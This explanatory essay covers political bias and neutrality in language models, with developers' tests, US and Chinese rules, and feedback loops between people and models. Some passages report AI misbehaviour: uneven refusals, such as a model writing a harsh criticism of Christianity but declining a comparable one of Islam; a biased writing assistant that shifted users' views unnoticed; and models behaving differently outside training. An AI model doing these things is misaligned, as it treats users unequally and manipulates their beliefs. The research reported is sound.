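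These are value judgements, and OpenAI calls deciding what counts as "helpful and safe" "inherently value-laden". OpenAI says that anyone at the company can comment on the text or propose changes, dozens of employees have written parts of it, and a group from different departments approves the final version. The public can also send in criticism, which OpenAI says has led to many changes. This process involves more people than a single designer, but far fewer than the number whose writing the models learned from or the number who use them.

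Anthropic and OpenAI use their written rules differently in training. Anthropic wrote its constitution mainly for Claude to read and says that it directly shapes Claude's behaviour. *Claude's new constitution* explains that Claude uses the document to produce training data, including sample conversations and rankings of possible answers. The written rules therefore help determine both the examples and the comparisons that Bhatia and colleagues studied. OpenAI wrote its document mainly for people, and it describes the behaviour the company wants without fully explaining how to produce it. Staff train models towards that behaviour using several methods, including deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written rules before it answers.

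Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not match the constitution's ideals, and OpenAI gives several reasons why its models may not follow its rules. Training may lag behind a new rule or accidentally teach something that conflicts with it, and no training can cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. The models whose politics changed after they learned about sports teams are a small example of how unpredictable the effects of training can be.

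In March 2026 OpenAI published tests that cover as many of its rules as possible, with a few examples of each. Its newer models followed the rules better than its older ones. The company believes most of the improvement is real, though a little of it comes from judging old models by rules written after their release. OpenAI wrote both the rules and the tests. A handful of examples also can't show whether a model is objective across the range of political questions. Specialised tests of even-handedness, which other researchers have also built, are better suited to that.

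Outsiders can still compare a model's behaviour with a published rule. OpenAI says that one purpose of its document is to let people tell whether a behaviour is intended or a mistake. Bladon and Bent measured Qwen's preference for China in detail, but they could not tell whether anyone at Alibaba had intended it.

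## Whether a model can be politically neutral

OpenAI wants its models to be objective by default, Anthropic wants Claude to be even-handed, and the US government has told its agencies to buy only language models that are ideologically neutral. All three want some kind of neutrality, but the word has at least five meanings, and an answer can be neutral in one sense and not in another.

### Five answers to one question

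Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether her country should admit more immigrants. Polls there show that 25% of the public want more immigration, 45% want less and the rest want no change. How the chatbot should respond depends on what "neutral" means.

| Meaning of "neutral" | What the chatbot would do |
|---|---|
| Declining to take sides | Say that it doesn't give opinions on immigration policy, and perhaps explain the current rules |
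| Treating each side equally | Make the case for more immigration and the case for less, with the same care and at the same length |
| Matching public opinion | Give nearly twice as much space to the case for less immigration as to the case for more |
| Stating only what the evidence supports | Report what research has found about wages, taxes and crime, and add that research can't settle how much each should count |
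| Being acceptable to people of differing views | Give an answer that both supporters and opponents of immigration would call fair |

A chatbot can't always do all five. Suppose careful studies agreed that immigration had hardly changed wages. A chatbot that made an equally strong case for each side might have to present weak evidence of large changes as if it were strong. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, call this "both-sidesism". A chatbot that matched public opinion would repeat any mistake most of the public made, and would have to answer the same question differently in a country where opinion differed.

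Declining to answer avoids these problems but gives the user little help. Fisher and colleagues add that a refusal can harm people, for example by keeping members of a minority from learning their rights. A model also favours one side if it refuses the other side's requests more often, even though no single refusal contains an opinion.

Whether an answer is acceptable depends on the audience. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that Andrew Hall, a political economist there, and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly see a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. With a small change to the prompt, many models gave answers that more users trusted. But people can trust an answer that is wrong, and Fisher and colleagues cite research showing that people prefer models that reinforce their own views. A chatbot could therefore please both supporters and opponents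 of immigration by agreeing with each. Fisher and colleagues call this reflective neutrality and list it as one way to approximate neutrality. They also list its opposite, uniform neutrality, in which the model gives the same answer regardless of any information it has about the user.

### The argument that neutrality is impossible

Anyone who answers the immigration question has to choose which facts to mention, what to call people who entered the country without permission, and what baseline to use. Asking whether to admit "more" immigrants makes today's level the baseline, and someone who believes in open borders could complain that a debate between slightly more and slightly fewer excludes their view.

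*The Model as One Rater Among Several* (Gara, 2026) gives an example of the baseline problem. Gara had nine language models place political parties in the Middle East and North Africa on scales from −10 to +10. The models mostly agreed, but they split sharply over some parties' attitudes to "the regime". They agreed on what had happened, but some took the regime to be the order that a party had helped to topple, while others took it to be the new order that the party was defending. Gara argues that no sharper definition can remove this disagreement, because choosing which order counts as the regime is itself a political judgement. A researcher could ask about each order separately, but anyone who wants a single score still has to choose between them.

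Fisher and colleagues give further reasons to think complete neutrality is impossible. There is no neutral point between left and right, because moderates have a political position too. Doing nothing helps whichever side is already stronger. Even the ideal of neutrality favours some values, such as tolerance and civility, over others. Because a language model's answers vary by chance, a model that is neutral on average can still give one user a slanted answer.

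Some of these reasons rule out only certain kinds of neutrality. The point about moderates applies to a chatbot that always recommends a compromise, but not to one that describes several positions and recommends none. The point about tolerance shows that a chatbot can't be neutral between people who want to settle disputes by argument and people who want to silence their opponents. It could still be neutral between two parties that accept elections, which is what most users who complain about bias seem to want.

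### Neutral aims and neutral effects

The claim that doing nothing helps the stronger side is about effects, and political philosophers have long distinguished neutral effects from neutral aims. Fisher and colleagues quote John Rawls, who wrote that neutrality may mean that a state does nothing "intended to favor or promote any particular comprehensive doctrine". A comprehensive doctrine is a person's general view of right and wrong and of how to live. A state that treats every religion alike has neutral aims, even if some religions gain members under its laws and others lose them.

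A chatbot can't guarantee neutral effects either. If most users have heard only the arguments against immigration, a perfectly balanced summary will probably make some of them more favourable to it. Fisher and colleagues point out that such effects are hard to predict, and that outsiders can't be sure of anyone's intentions.

Neutral aims are also too easy for a developer to claim. Rawls was writing about laws, and legislators can usually state their reasons for passing them. But a language model can pick up a slant that nobody at the company intended, so users can't infer much about its answers from the developer's good intentions.

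Equal treatment is easier to check than the developer's aims or the model's effect on users' beliefs, because researchers can give the model matching requests from both sides and compare the answers.

The best reply to the impossibility argument is that a model can be more or less neutral even if perfect neutrality is impossible. The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and Fisher and colleagues conclude that developers should try to approximate it. But people don't agree on how to measure neutrality. A chatbot that starts refusing all political questions becomes more neutral in the sense of declining to take sides, but not in the sense of stating what the evidence supports. Someone has to decide which measure to use, as with the fairness measures for COMPAS.

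Fisher and colleagues also suggest that a market of models could be neutral as a whole even if no single model is, provided that the models differ enough. A state can't offer this kind of neutrality, because its citizens live under one set of laws at a time. But the idea works only if people use several models, and someone who prefers to hear their own views may use just one.

### The trouble with questionnaires

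Early tests of political bias often gave models a questionnaire, such as the Political Compass, and made them agree or disagree with each statement. These tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but users rarely ask a chatbot to choose between "agree" and "disagree". Tam argues that forcing the choice may itself create a political lean.

The results are also unstable. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Röttger and colleagues comparing models' multiple-choice answers with what they write freely. It also cites Faulborn and colleagues (2025), who found that measures of political bias often change when researchers reword the prompt. Faulborn and colleagues also found that models trained to follow instructions generally leaned further left, so the instability doesn't make every result meaningless. But a single questionnaire, worded one way, is poor evidence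 of where a model stands.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) criticises multiple-choice tests for covering only a narrow part of what users do. OpenAI wrote roughly 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic. On immigration, a neutral version asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The most heated conservative version calls immigration an invasion, and the most heated liberal version calls border policy racist.

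Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 thinking, then graded each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). It checked for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to answer without good reason. The grading combines several senses of neutrality, since both taking sides and declining to engage count against a model.

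OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30% lower than their predecessors o3 and GPT-4o, whose worst-case scores were 0.138 and 0.107. Bias appeared mostly in answers to heated questions, and heated liberal questions affected the models more than heated conservative ones. The sample answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity didn't score zero either.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed signs of political bias. That is a share of all answers, and most conversations with ChatGPT have nothing to do with politics. If only one answer in a thousand were political, nearly a tenth of the political answers could be biased and the overall share would still be below 0.01%.

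Anthropic published *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) a month later, as the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as a request for an essay supporting a policy and a request for one opposing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, counting a model as even-handed on a pair if it helped both sides with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence.

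Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89%, and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic also measured how often the models mentioned opposing views and how often they refused. Opus 4.1 mentioned opposing views most often, at 46%, and Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%.

Small gaps between these scores mean little. The Claude models were instructed to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini were not, because Anthropic included each company's own instructions only where they were public. Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can noticeably affect the results. The scores also depend on the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5, used as a second grader, sometimes passed pairs in which one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The two graders disagreed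 most about Llama 4.

Anthropic's test measures equal treatment, so a model could score 100% by writing two equally persuasive and equally false essays. The test covers mainly American politics. It also looks at only one answer at a time, although a model that starts out balanced may drift towards the user's opinion in a longer conversation.

### Training a model to be consistent

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (May 2026) tested newer models with a stricter method. They paired subjects from opposite sides of American politics, such as Obama and Reagan, or gun control and the right to bear arms, and asked each model to argue for and against both. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long, harsh criticism of Christianity but refused to make what it called a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered a more careful criticism instead.

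The sentiment consistency score compares the tone and framing of the two answers, using a list of 38 manipulative techniques. The helpfulness consistency score measures how directly each answer does what the user asked. Phan and colleagues wanted both because a model can score well on either one and still answer badly. A model that hedges everything will give answers that match in tone but are useless, while one that enthusiastically argues for whatever the user wants will be helpful to everyone but may use different manipulative techniques for each side.

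They then trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, to do well on both, using roughly 500 prompts for each. On the prompts about tone, the reward was the balance score multiplied by a helpfulness score, so a balanced but useless answer earned nothing.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
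| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

The small model's large improvement is good evidence that a developer can move a model towards equal treatment. The trained model could be expected to beat the others, because its training rewarded it for avoiding the same list of techniques that the test checked for. However, Phan and colleagues used a different model as the grader for the test, and they report that the gains carried over to tests with other kinds of prompts, including Anthropic's.

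The name "helpfulness consistency" is also misleading, because the score is the average helpfulness of all the answers. A model that is fully helpful to the left and half as helpful to the right scores 75%, and so does a model that gives each side full help half the time and half as much help the rest of the time. Only the sentiment score, which compares the two answers directly, could reveal the difference.

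The impossibility argument applies here too. For each topic used to train the model's tone, another model wrote a left-leaning answer and a right-leaning one, and the training rewarded answers midway between them. If the left-leaning answer were more extreme than the right-leaning one, the midpoint would shift to the left. Someone also chose Reagan as Obama's counterpart. These choices may be reasonable, but the trained model is neutral only relative to them.

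### The language of the question

Most of these tests use American English. In a November 2026 study, Amayuelas and colleagues asked 11 models to write about 14 topics in 16 languages. For every combination, they collected ten passages arguing for a position, ten arguing against it and ten meant to be neutral, about 74,000 in all. They then calculated where the neutral passages fell on a line between the model's own arguments for and against, which they call the model's neutral point.

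Rewording a request in the same language accounted for 88% of the variation between individual passages. Of the remaining 12%, which followed a pattern, the language of the prompt explained 62% and the choice of model explained 12%. Switching from English to Greek may therefore change the slant of the answers more than switching from one company's model to another's.

No language consistently moved the models towards one side. A language might move them one way on democracy and the other way on gender, so a developer can't fix the problem by applying one correction to each language. The pattern was similar across models from nine developers in five countries, which suggests that it doesn't come from any one company's training.

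The cause is less certain. All the models received the same translated phrases, so a slightly loaded translation would have affected all of them alike. Amayuelas and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of a language from the effect of their own wording. Their measure also shows only whether what a model treats as neutral changes between languages, not in which language, if any, it is correct.

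The 88% figure shows that testers can't remove the instability just by replacing questionnaires with free writing. The usual remedy is to average over many wordings. If the pattern makes up 12% of the variation between single passages, averaging ten passages cuts the part due to wording from 88 to 8.8, and the pattern then makes up 12/(12 + 8.8), or about 58%, of the remaining variation. A journalist who asks a chatbot only one question therefore learns very little about its politics.

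Amayuelas and colleagues also graded 12,318 pairs of answers using a version of Anthropic's method, and found 14.5% of them uneven. Gender, immigration and climate change were the worst topics for every model, and the unevenness was always in the same direction. But when three different models graded the same pairs, the share graded as even-handed ranged from 86% to 97%. That range is wider than the gap between the best five models in Anthropic's test, so a ranking of those models could depend on which model does the grading.

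### What the US government asks for

President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed in July 2025, tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty. This treats neutrality as stating what the evidence supports. "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

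Developers also "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments", unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. Because the rule covers only intentional encoding, a developer whose model picked up a slant by accident has not broken it. The order also lets companies comply by disclosing such judgments, for example by publishing the model's instructions, so a model with open political opinions might comply. Disclosure lets buyers know what they are getting, but it doesn't make the model neutral in any of the five senses.

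Some of the order's complaints would be fair from any political side, such as the complaint that an image generator changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and America's founders. But the order also counts "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that distort AI. Researchers study both, and a model that reported their findings accurately could satisfy the truth-seeking principle but seem to violate the neutrality principle. The order also names only one side's ideas as dogma, so people who hold those ideas are unlikely to see it as neutral.

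The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued that December, repeated the principle without the words "such as DEI". It gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement rules. Agencies that want more evidence can ask a company for the results of bias tests, such as a test with pairs of political prompts. So in practice a company may be able to show neutrality by showing equal treatment. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

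Agencies have since taken different approaches. The General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for much of the government, drafted a clause that drew objections from Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final version, which took effect on 19 October 2026, mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and no longer bans "partisan or ideological judgments" (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Companies must make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and stop using one at any time. These terms are closer to asking for evidence and for silence about opinions than to the original order.

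A day later, the Pentagon sent its buyers standard contract language for enforcing both of the order's principles. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the memo calls compliance with the White House's directives mandatory. So the order remained in force in late 2026, but a company selling to two parts of the government could face different definitions of the same requirement.

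### What the Chinese government asks for

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* have applied to services offered to the public in mainland China since August 2023. According to the consultancy Asia Growth Partners, Article 4 requires companies to "uphold socialist core values", an official list that includes patriotism, harmony, democracy and freedom. The article also requires them to prevent bias and discrimination. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* still includes the generative AI rules in the current framework. Separate measures for chatbots that imitate people took effect in July 2026.

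The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in effect since November 2025, sets numerical thresholds for general duties like these. Companies must check samples from each source of training data and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". At least 90% of a model's sampled answers must be free of 31 listed risks. Companies must also train and test their annotators on the relevant laws before they label data. The standard's American translators doubt how far the authorities can enforce its stricter parts, given how fast Chinese companies release new models.

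Requiring a model to uphold a list of values is the opposite of neutrality in Rawls's sense, because the state is openly promoting a doctrine. The ban on discrimination protects groups of people and doesn't require equal treatment of political opinions. The standard also calls for companies to bring answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". The reference to scientific knowledge resembles neutrality in the sense of stating what the evidence supports. "Mainstream perception" seems to mean public opinion, which is hard to know in a country where the government scripts much of the news.

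The standard also limits how far a model can avoid politics by refusing to answer. A model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that try to draw out illegal content, and must answer all others.

China's rules openly promote particular values, while the US order promotes a view of diversity policy under the name of neutrality. But the US order covers only the models the government buys, and companies can sell any other model to the public. China's rules leave users much less choice because they cover chatbots offered to the public.

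A company that sells in both countries may have to satisfy both governments. The Office of Management and Budget's memo lets American agencies ask whether a company has changed a model to comply with another government's rules.

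## Whether machine learning is a joint process between people and algorithms

Some sociologists and anthropologists think that people and algorithms learn from each other, and that it is a mistake to study either alone. People change what they write and do after using a model, and companies then train new models on the results. The US and Chinese rules on chatbots mostly apply to the companies that supply them, which makes more sense if a company finishes training a model before anyone uses it.

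### Two senses of "learning"

Engineers say that a program learns if it gets better at a task as it receives more data. A comment filter learns in this sense if it sorts new comments more accurately after training on 10,000 examples than after 1,000, even if it doesn't understand what an insult is. The essay *learning machine learning* follows the computer scientist Philip Agre in warning that naming a technique after a human ability can hide the differences between the two.

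Social scientists use the word "learning" more broadly. *Loops, ladders and links* (Fourcade and Johns, 2020) defines social learning as all the processes through which a society passes on its ways of knowing, acting and relating to other people. Learning in this sense means becoming able to take part in a shared practice. For example, a newspaper's new moderator learns the written definition of abuse, but also which regular readers are joking, when to ask a colleague, and how to argue for changing the definition.

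A filter could pass every test without taking part in the moderators' arguments about the rules. A moderator who persuades colleagues to change those rules will score worse on a test that uses the old labels. So people who disagree about whether machines learn may only be using the word "learn" differently. But they can also disagree about facts, such as how much a model's behaviour depends on people and how much theirs depends on the model.

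### Does the algorithm learn by itself?

One view is that the algorithm does the learning and people only supply the material. Someone who writes an algebra textbook doesn't learn algebra each time a pupil does. Similarly, annotators supply labels and engineers supply a loss function, but only the model improves. Nobody chose the comment filter's weight for "moron", and a large model can pick up patterns its designers have never noticed. The education writer Downes has often argued that people and artificial neural networks learn in more or less the same way. If he is right, it would be odd to say that only people really learn.

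The textbook comparison leaves out the fact that the people who build a model also design its tests and score the results. If annotators change their minds about which comments are abusive, a filter that used to count as improving may now count as getting worse, although nothing inside it has changed.

Others deny that the algorithm learns at all. Margaryan argues in *Why Machine Learning Is a Misnomer* (2026) that current algorithms are fundamentally different from human learners, who act on purposes of their own. The philosopher D. W. Hamlyn, quoted in *Is machine learning real learning?*, held that learning must involve gaining knowledge through experience, so "being conditioned is not a form of learning". Training a filter looks a lot like conditioning, because the program adjusts the weights to reduce the loss and the filter never has a reason to believe that "moron" is an insult.

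In *Play it again*, Reigeluth (2023) draws on the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon's distinction between training and learning. An animal or machine in training adapts its behaviour to a goal that someone else has set, while a learner can change the goal. An algorithm can lower its loss, but it can't decide that the loss function measures the wrong thing. Reigeluth suggests that, by this standard, "machine training" would be a more accurate name for most of what engineers do.

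These definitions are strict. Hamlyn's seems to exclude a dog that has learned to sit, which few people would accept. Guile (2023) makes a more limited claim that is easier to defend. He treats machine learning as a cultural tool that learns by finding patterns in data, though this learning is much narrower than what social theorists mean by the word. On this account, a comment filter has learned to sort comments without learning to be a moderator.

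### The case for learning together

In *What Should an Anthropology of Algorithms Do?*, the anthropologist Seaver describes an engineer, Brad, who built automatic playlists at a music recommendation company. Brad would adjust a setting, such as how much a song's popularity counted, and listen to the result. If he liked it, he asked a teammate to listen, then the whole team and its manager. Next, the company tried the new setting on its own staff and on small groups of users. If people at any of these stages disliked the music or listened less, the team could change the settings again.

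Seaver concludes that "there is no such thing as an algorithmic decision", because many human decisions lie behind each one. If you can't see a person in the loop, he writes, you need to look for a bigger loop. His best evidence is a sudden change to Google Photos. In 2015 the programmer Jacky Alciné found that it had tagged a picture of him and a friend, who are both African American, as showing gorillas. The tag was gone by the next day. Wired later reported that Google's engineers had simply blocked the system from labelling most non-human primates. To explain why the tag disappeared, you would need to know what the engineers did as well as how the learning algorithm worked.

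Fourcade and Johns emphasise how users adapt to machine learning systems. People who want a platform to show their posts learn to post often and reply to others, and some pay for services that tell them when to post. Uber warned passengers on its Egyptian website that their own rating might fall if they never rated their drivers. Fourcade and Johns say such people make themselves "learnable" by producing the kind of data the system can use.

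In *The Epistemic and Performative Dynamics of Machine Learning Praxis*, Kockelman gives an example that would fit the zip code reader in Buffalo. Once a post office sorts letters by machine, letters with unusually written digits may go astray. This gives people a reason to write digits in a way the machine can read, so a model of how people write can become a standard for how they should write. The people Hacking describes also change in response to how they are classified, but Kockelman points out that the machine's categories can change too, when engineers retrain it on the new handwriting.

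### Three different claims

People who call machine learning a joint process may mean that people cause the model to learn what it does, that people adjust to the model, or that the people and the model form a single learner. Each claim needs different evidence.

Researchers can show that people cause what a model learns by changing one human decision, keeping everything else the same and training the model again. Bhatia and colleagues did this by swapping one set of example answers for another, and the model's stances changed. This is strong evidence, but it is compatible with the view that only the algorithm learns, since teachers also cause what their pupils learn.

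To show that people adjust to a model, researchers need to compare people who have used it with similar people who haven't, preferably with random assignment. Kockelman suggests another method: leaving the model unchanged and measuring its loss on new data over time. His example is a model that predicts children's weight from their age. If parents treat the prediction as a target and change what their children eat, the children's weights may move closer to it, which would lower the loss even though nobody has improved the model. Weights can also change for other reasons, so this method needs a comparison group too.

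The claim that people and a model form one learner is the hardest to test. It draws on Edwin Hutchins, who argued in 1995 that the memory of landing speeds in an airliner's cockpit is spread over people and objects, because the pilots look up the speeds on a card and set markers on a dial. *Machine learning and human learning* (Guile and Popov, 2024) applies this idea, called distributed cognition, to professionals who work with machine learning in fields such as medicine and architecture.

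One possible test of whether a person and an algorithm learn jointly is to separate them. Suppose a radiologist and a diagnostic model have worked together for a year, with regular retraining, and now make fewer mistakes as a pair. Researchers could pair the radiologist with a different model that is just as accurate alone, and pair the old model with an equally good radiologist. If both new pairs did as well as the old one, there would be little reason to call the original pair a single learner. If they did worse, some of what the original pair had learned must have depended on the partnership. But even then, one could say that the radiologist and the model had each learned about the other. Calling them one learner may help researchers decide what to study without stating a further fact about the pair.

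### Predictions that change the outcome

Computer scientists have studied what happens when people adjust to a model and engineers retrain it on the results. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that predicts an applicant is likely to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

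Suppose a video platform predicts what share of visitors will click on a video, and displays the video more prominently if the prediction is high. Without any promotion, 30% of visitors would click. The prediction adds half its own value, so

outcome = 0.3 + 0.5 × last prediction.

The platform starts with a prediction of 0 and observes that 30% of visitors click. It retrains the model, which now predicts 0.3, and the video moves up the page. The share who click becomes 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45. The next model predicts 0.45, and the share rises to 0.525. The predictions approach 0.6, because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6, and the gap halves each time. If the platform had started with a prediction of 1, the next predictions would have been 0.8, 0.7 and 0.65, also approaching 0.6.

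Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, meaning that retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model. At 0.6 the model is exactly right on average, so a test of its accuracy would reveal no error, even though half of the clicks come from the model's own influence. Similarly, a bank could correctly predict that 20% of a group will default when only 10% would have defaulted at an ordinary interest rate.

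Whether the loop settles depends on how strongly the last prediction affects the outcome. In the table, the outcome is always 0.3 plus some multiple of the last prediction.

| Multiple of the last prediction | Predictions, starting from 0 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 0.3, 0.45, 0.525, … | Settles at 0.6 |
| −0.5 | 0, 0.3, 0.15, 0.225, … | Settles at 0.2 |
| 1 | 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, … | Rises until it reaches some limit |
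| −1 | 0, 0.3, 0, 0.3, … | Alternates for ever |

In general, this kind of loop settles from any starting point only if the multiple is between −1 and 1. A negative multiple means that the prediction pushes the outcome in the opposite direction, as when an app predicts that a road will be clear and drivers crowd onto it as a result.

A loop may also fail to settle if people react abruptly to predictions. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A model that predicts 0 produces an outcome of 1, so the next model predicts 1, which produces an outcome of 0. No prediction can be correct. The best the designers can do is predict 0.5 every time, which is always off by 0.5.

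For more complicated models, Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a stable model if the loss function is suitably shaped and small changes in the model cause only small changes in the data. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), when people react strongly to the model's predictions, a single stable model may not exist or may be extremely hard to compute.

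Hardt (2026) is more optimistic in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. He assumes that part of the outcome, such as the quality of a video, doesn't depend on the model. He proves that retraining can settle even when the model's influence is much larger than this part, provided the engineers add a penalty for large predictions. Suppose each prediction adds 1.2 times its own value to the outcome, which would normally make the predictions grow without limit. With a penalty that halves every new prediction, the prediction for a video with 0.3 of its own appeal settles at 0.375, and the prediction for one with 0.6 settles at 0.75. These predictions are inaccurate, but they rank the two videos correctly.

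This result depends on the model influencing both videos equally. Suppose 30% of visitors would click on one video without promotion and 40% on another, but the platform promotes the first more heavily, so that the multiples are 0.5 and 0.2. The first video settles at 60% and the second at 50%, so the less appealing video ranks higher. Hardt allows for such differences and confirms that the ranking may then not match the videos' real appeal.

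His work also offers a way to measure a model's influence. In the first example, the predictions rose by 0.3 and then by 0.15. Dividing the second rise by the first gives the model's influence, 0.5, from which the platform can work out that the video's own appeal is 0.3. But the calculation works only if nothing else changed between the two rounds. In *The problem of researching a recursive society*, Beer (2022) describes how hard it is to study a society in which many such loops have operated on top of one another for years. A platform that retrains its own model has a much better chance of measuring the effect than a sociologist who studies it later.

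### What happens to people who use models

Experiments can test whether people respond to a model in the way the mathematics assumes. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had a writing assistant, based on the language model GPT-3, that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Another 500 people judged the opinions in the posts. Participants with the assistant were more likely to argue for the side it favoured, and their answers to a later survey shifted in the same direction.

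Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues have since found the same effect on other public issues, in two experiments with 2,582 people. Most participants did not notice that the suggestions were biased, and warning them before or after they wrote did not prevent the effect. Reading similar suggestions as ordinary text influenced people less than receiving them while writing, so seeing new arguments does not fully explain the effect.

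Some researchers worked on both studies, so a replication by an independent team would be more convincing. Participants answered the survey soon after writing, so it is unclear how long the change lasts. But even a short-lived change can alter what people post, and developers may train the next model on those posts.

In experiments with 1,401 people, published in 2024, Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot studied how bias passes from people to algorithms and back. In one experiment, participants looked briefly at groups of 12 faces and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. The correct answers were evenly divided, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained a neural network on these answers, and its output was "more sad" 65% of the time. New participants, whose answers were almost perfectly balanced at first, came to answer "more sad"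 about 56% of the time after seeing the network's answers.

The bias grew from 3 percentage points in the first group to 15 in the network, which passed on about 6 to the second group. If this happened at every round, the bias would double each time instead of settling, though not for long, because the network's share of "sad" answers can't exceed 100%. Glickman and Sharot tested only one round and did not train a second network on the altered judgements.

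In 2023 Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute had already found that people who classified images with the help of a biased system kept making the system's mistakes after the help stopped. Adjusting to a model can also help people. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, participants who worked with an accurate system became more accurate.

All these studies support the claim that people adjust to models, but they don't show that the people and the model become one learner. Two people can influence each other's opinions and still be separate learners.

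### A program that teaches itself a game

Self-play is the hardest case for the view that machine learning is always a joint process between people and algorithms. In 2017 David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without studying any human games. It started by playing at random and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won all 100 games against the earlier program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

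Before each move, the program used its neural network to explore possible continuations. Training then adjusted the network to predict which moves this search would select and who would win the game. The search usually selected slightly better moves than the network alone, so the network kept improving. The labels came from the games, so nobody had to judge whether a move was good.

The human judgement in AlphaGo Zero is in the rules. The first player in Go has an advantage, so the second player receives extra points, 7.5 in AlphaGo Zero's training. People chose that number to make the game fair, and a different number would change which positions are winning. Silver and colleagues also decided to count a win by half a point the same as a win by fifty. These decisions set the program's goal but gave it very little information about how to reach it.

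Professional Go players changed how they played after Go programs surpassed humans. Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, and found that the players then made better decisions and tried new moves more often. The researchers used a Go program to judge the decisions, so the finding partly means that people began to play more like machines. AlphaGo Zero didn't learn from any of these games, so the influence went only one way.

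Seaver could reply that the loop is bigger than it looks, since engineers designed the network, watched it train and decided when to stop. They did, but every tool has designers. If any human contribution makes a process joint, all machine learning is joint by definition, and calling a particular system joint doesn't distinguish it from any other. Looking for a bigger loop is a good way to find the people who made a decision, but it can't measure how much they contributed.

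Reigeluth gives a better reply, with chess as his main example. He argues that engineers treated the game as a formal problem and neglected the social activity of playing it. People still play chess against each other, although computers beat them long ago. Similarly, AlphaGo Zero learned to win at Go, which is all that learning requires in the engineering sense, but it didn't learn to take part in the social activity of playing.

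Self-play also works only because the rules of Go determine the winner without human judgment. Comment moderation has no such rules, so two copies of a filter could label each other's comments for years without learning what readers consider abusive.

### Models that learn from other models

A model can also learn from text that another model wrote, as Olmo 3 did from some of its example answers. People's judgements then affect the new model indirectly, through at least one other model. For example, the neutral answers in WildChat may reflect OpenAI's decisions about GPT-3.5.

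Hardt uses the mathematics of feedback to work out what happens when developers repeatedly train new models on the output of earlier ones. Suppose 90% of each new model's training text comes from the previous model and 10% is fresh human writing. If each model matches its training text perfectly, its distance from the human writing shrinks by a tenth every round. After ten rounds, 0.9^10, or about 35%, of the original distance remains. So even a small share of human text gradually brings the models closer to human writing. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), an earlier survey of research on such loops, reported the more cautious result that retraining settles if the share of generated text is small enough.

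Without new human text, Hardt's ideal model never changes and keeps the judgements in its first training text. Real models train on limited samples, so some of those judgements disappear. Suppose one document in 1,000 expresses a rare opinion. If a model generates 1,000 documents for its successor, the chance that none of them contains that opinion is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, and once the opinion is lost, only new human text can restore it.

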